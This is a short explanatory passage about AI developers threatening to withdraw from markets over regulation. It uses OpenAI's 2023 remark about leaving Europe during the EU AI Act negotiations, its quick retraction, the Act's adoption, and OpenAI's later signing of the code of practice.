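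Developers sometimes threaten to leave a market over such rules. In May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would try to comply but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Within days he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 with duties for general-purpose models, and in 2025 OpenAI signed the voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet them.

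OpenAI had also lobbied for lighter rules, so its pressure may have influenced the text even though it stayed. It could easily have carried out its threat to leave Europe by blocking European users, without moving any chips, but it would have left those customers to its competitors.
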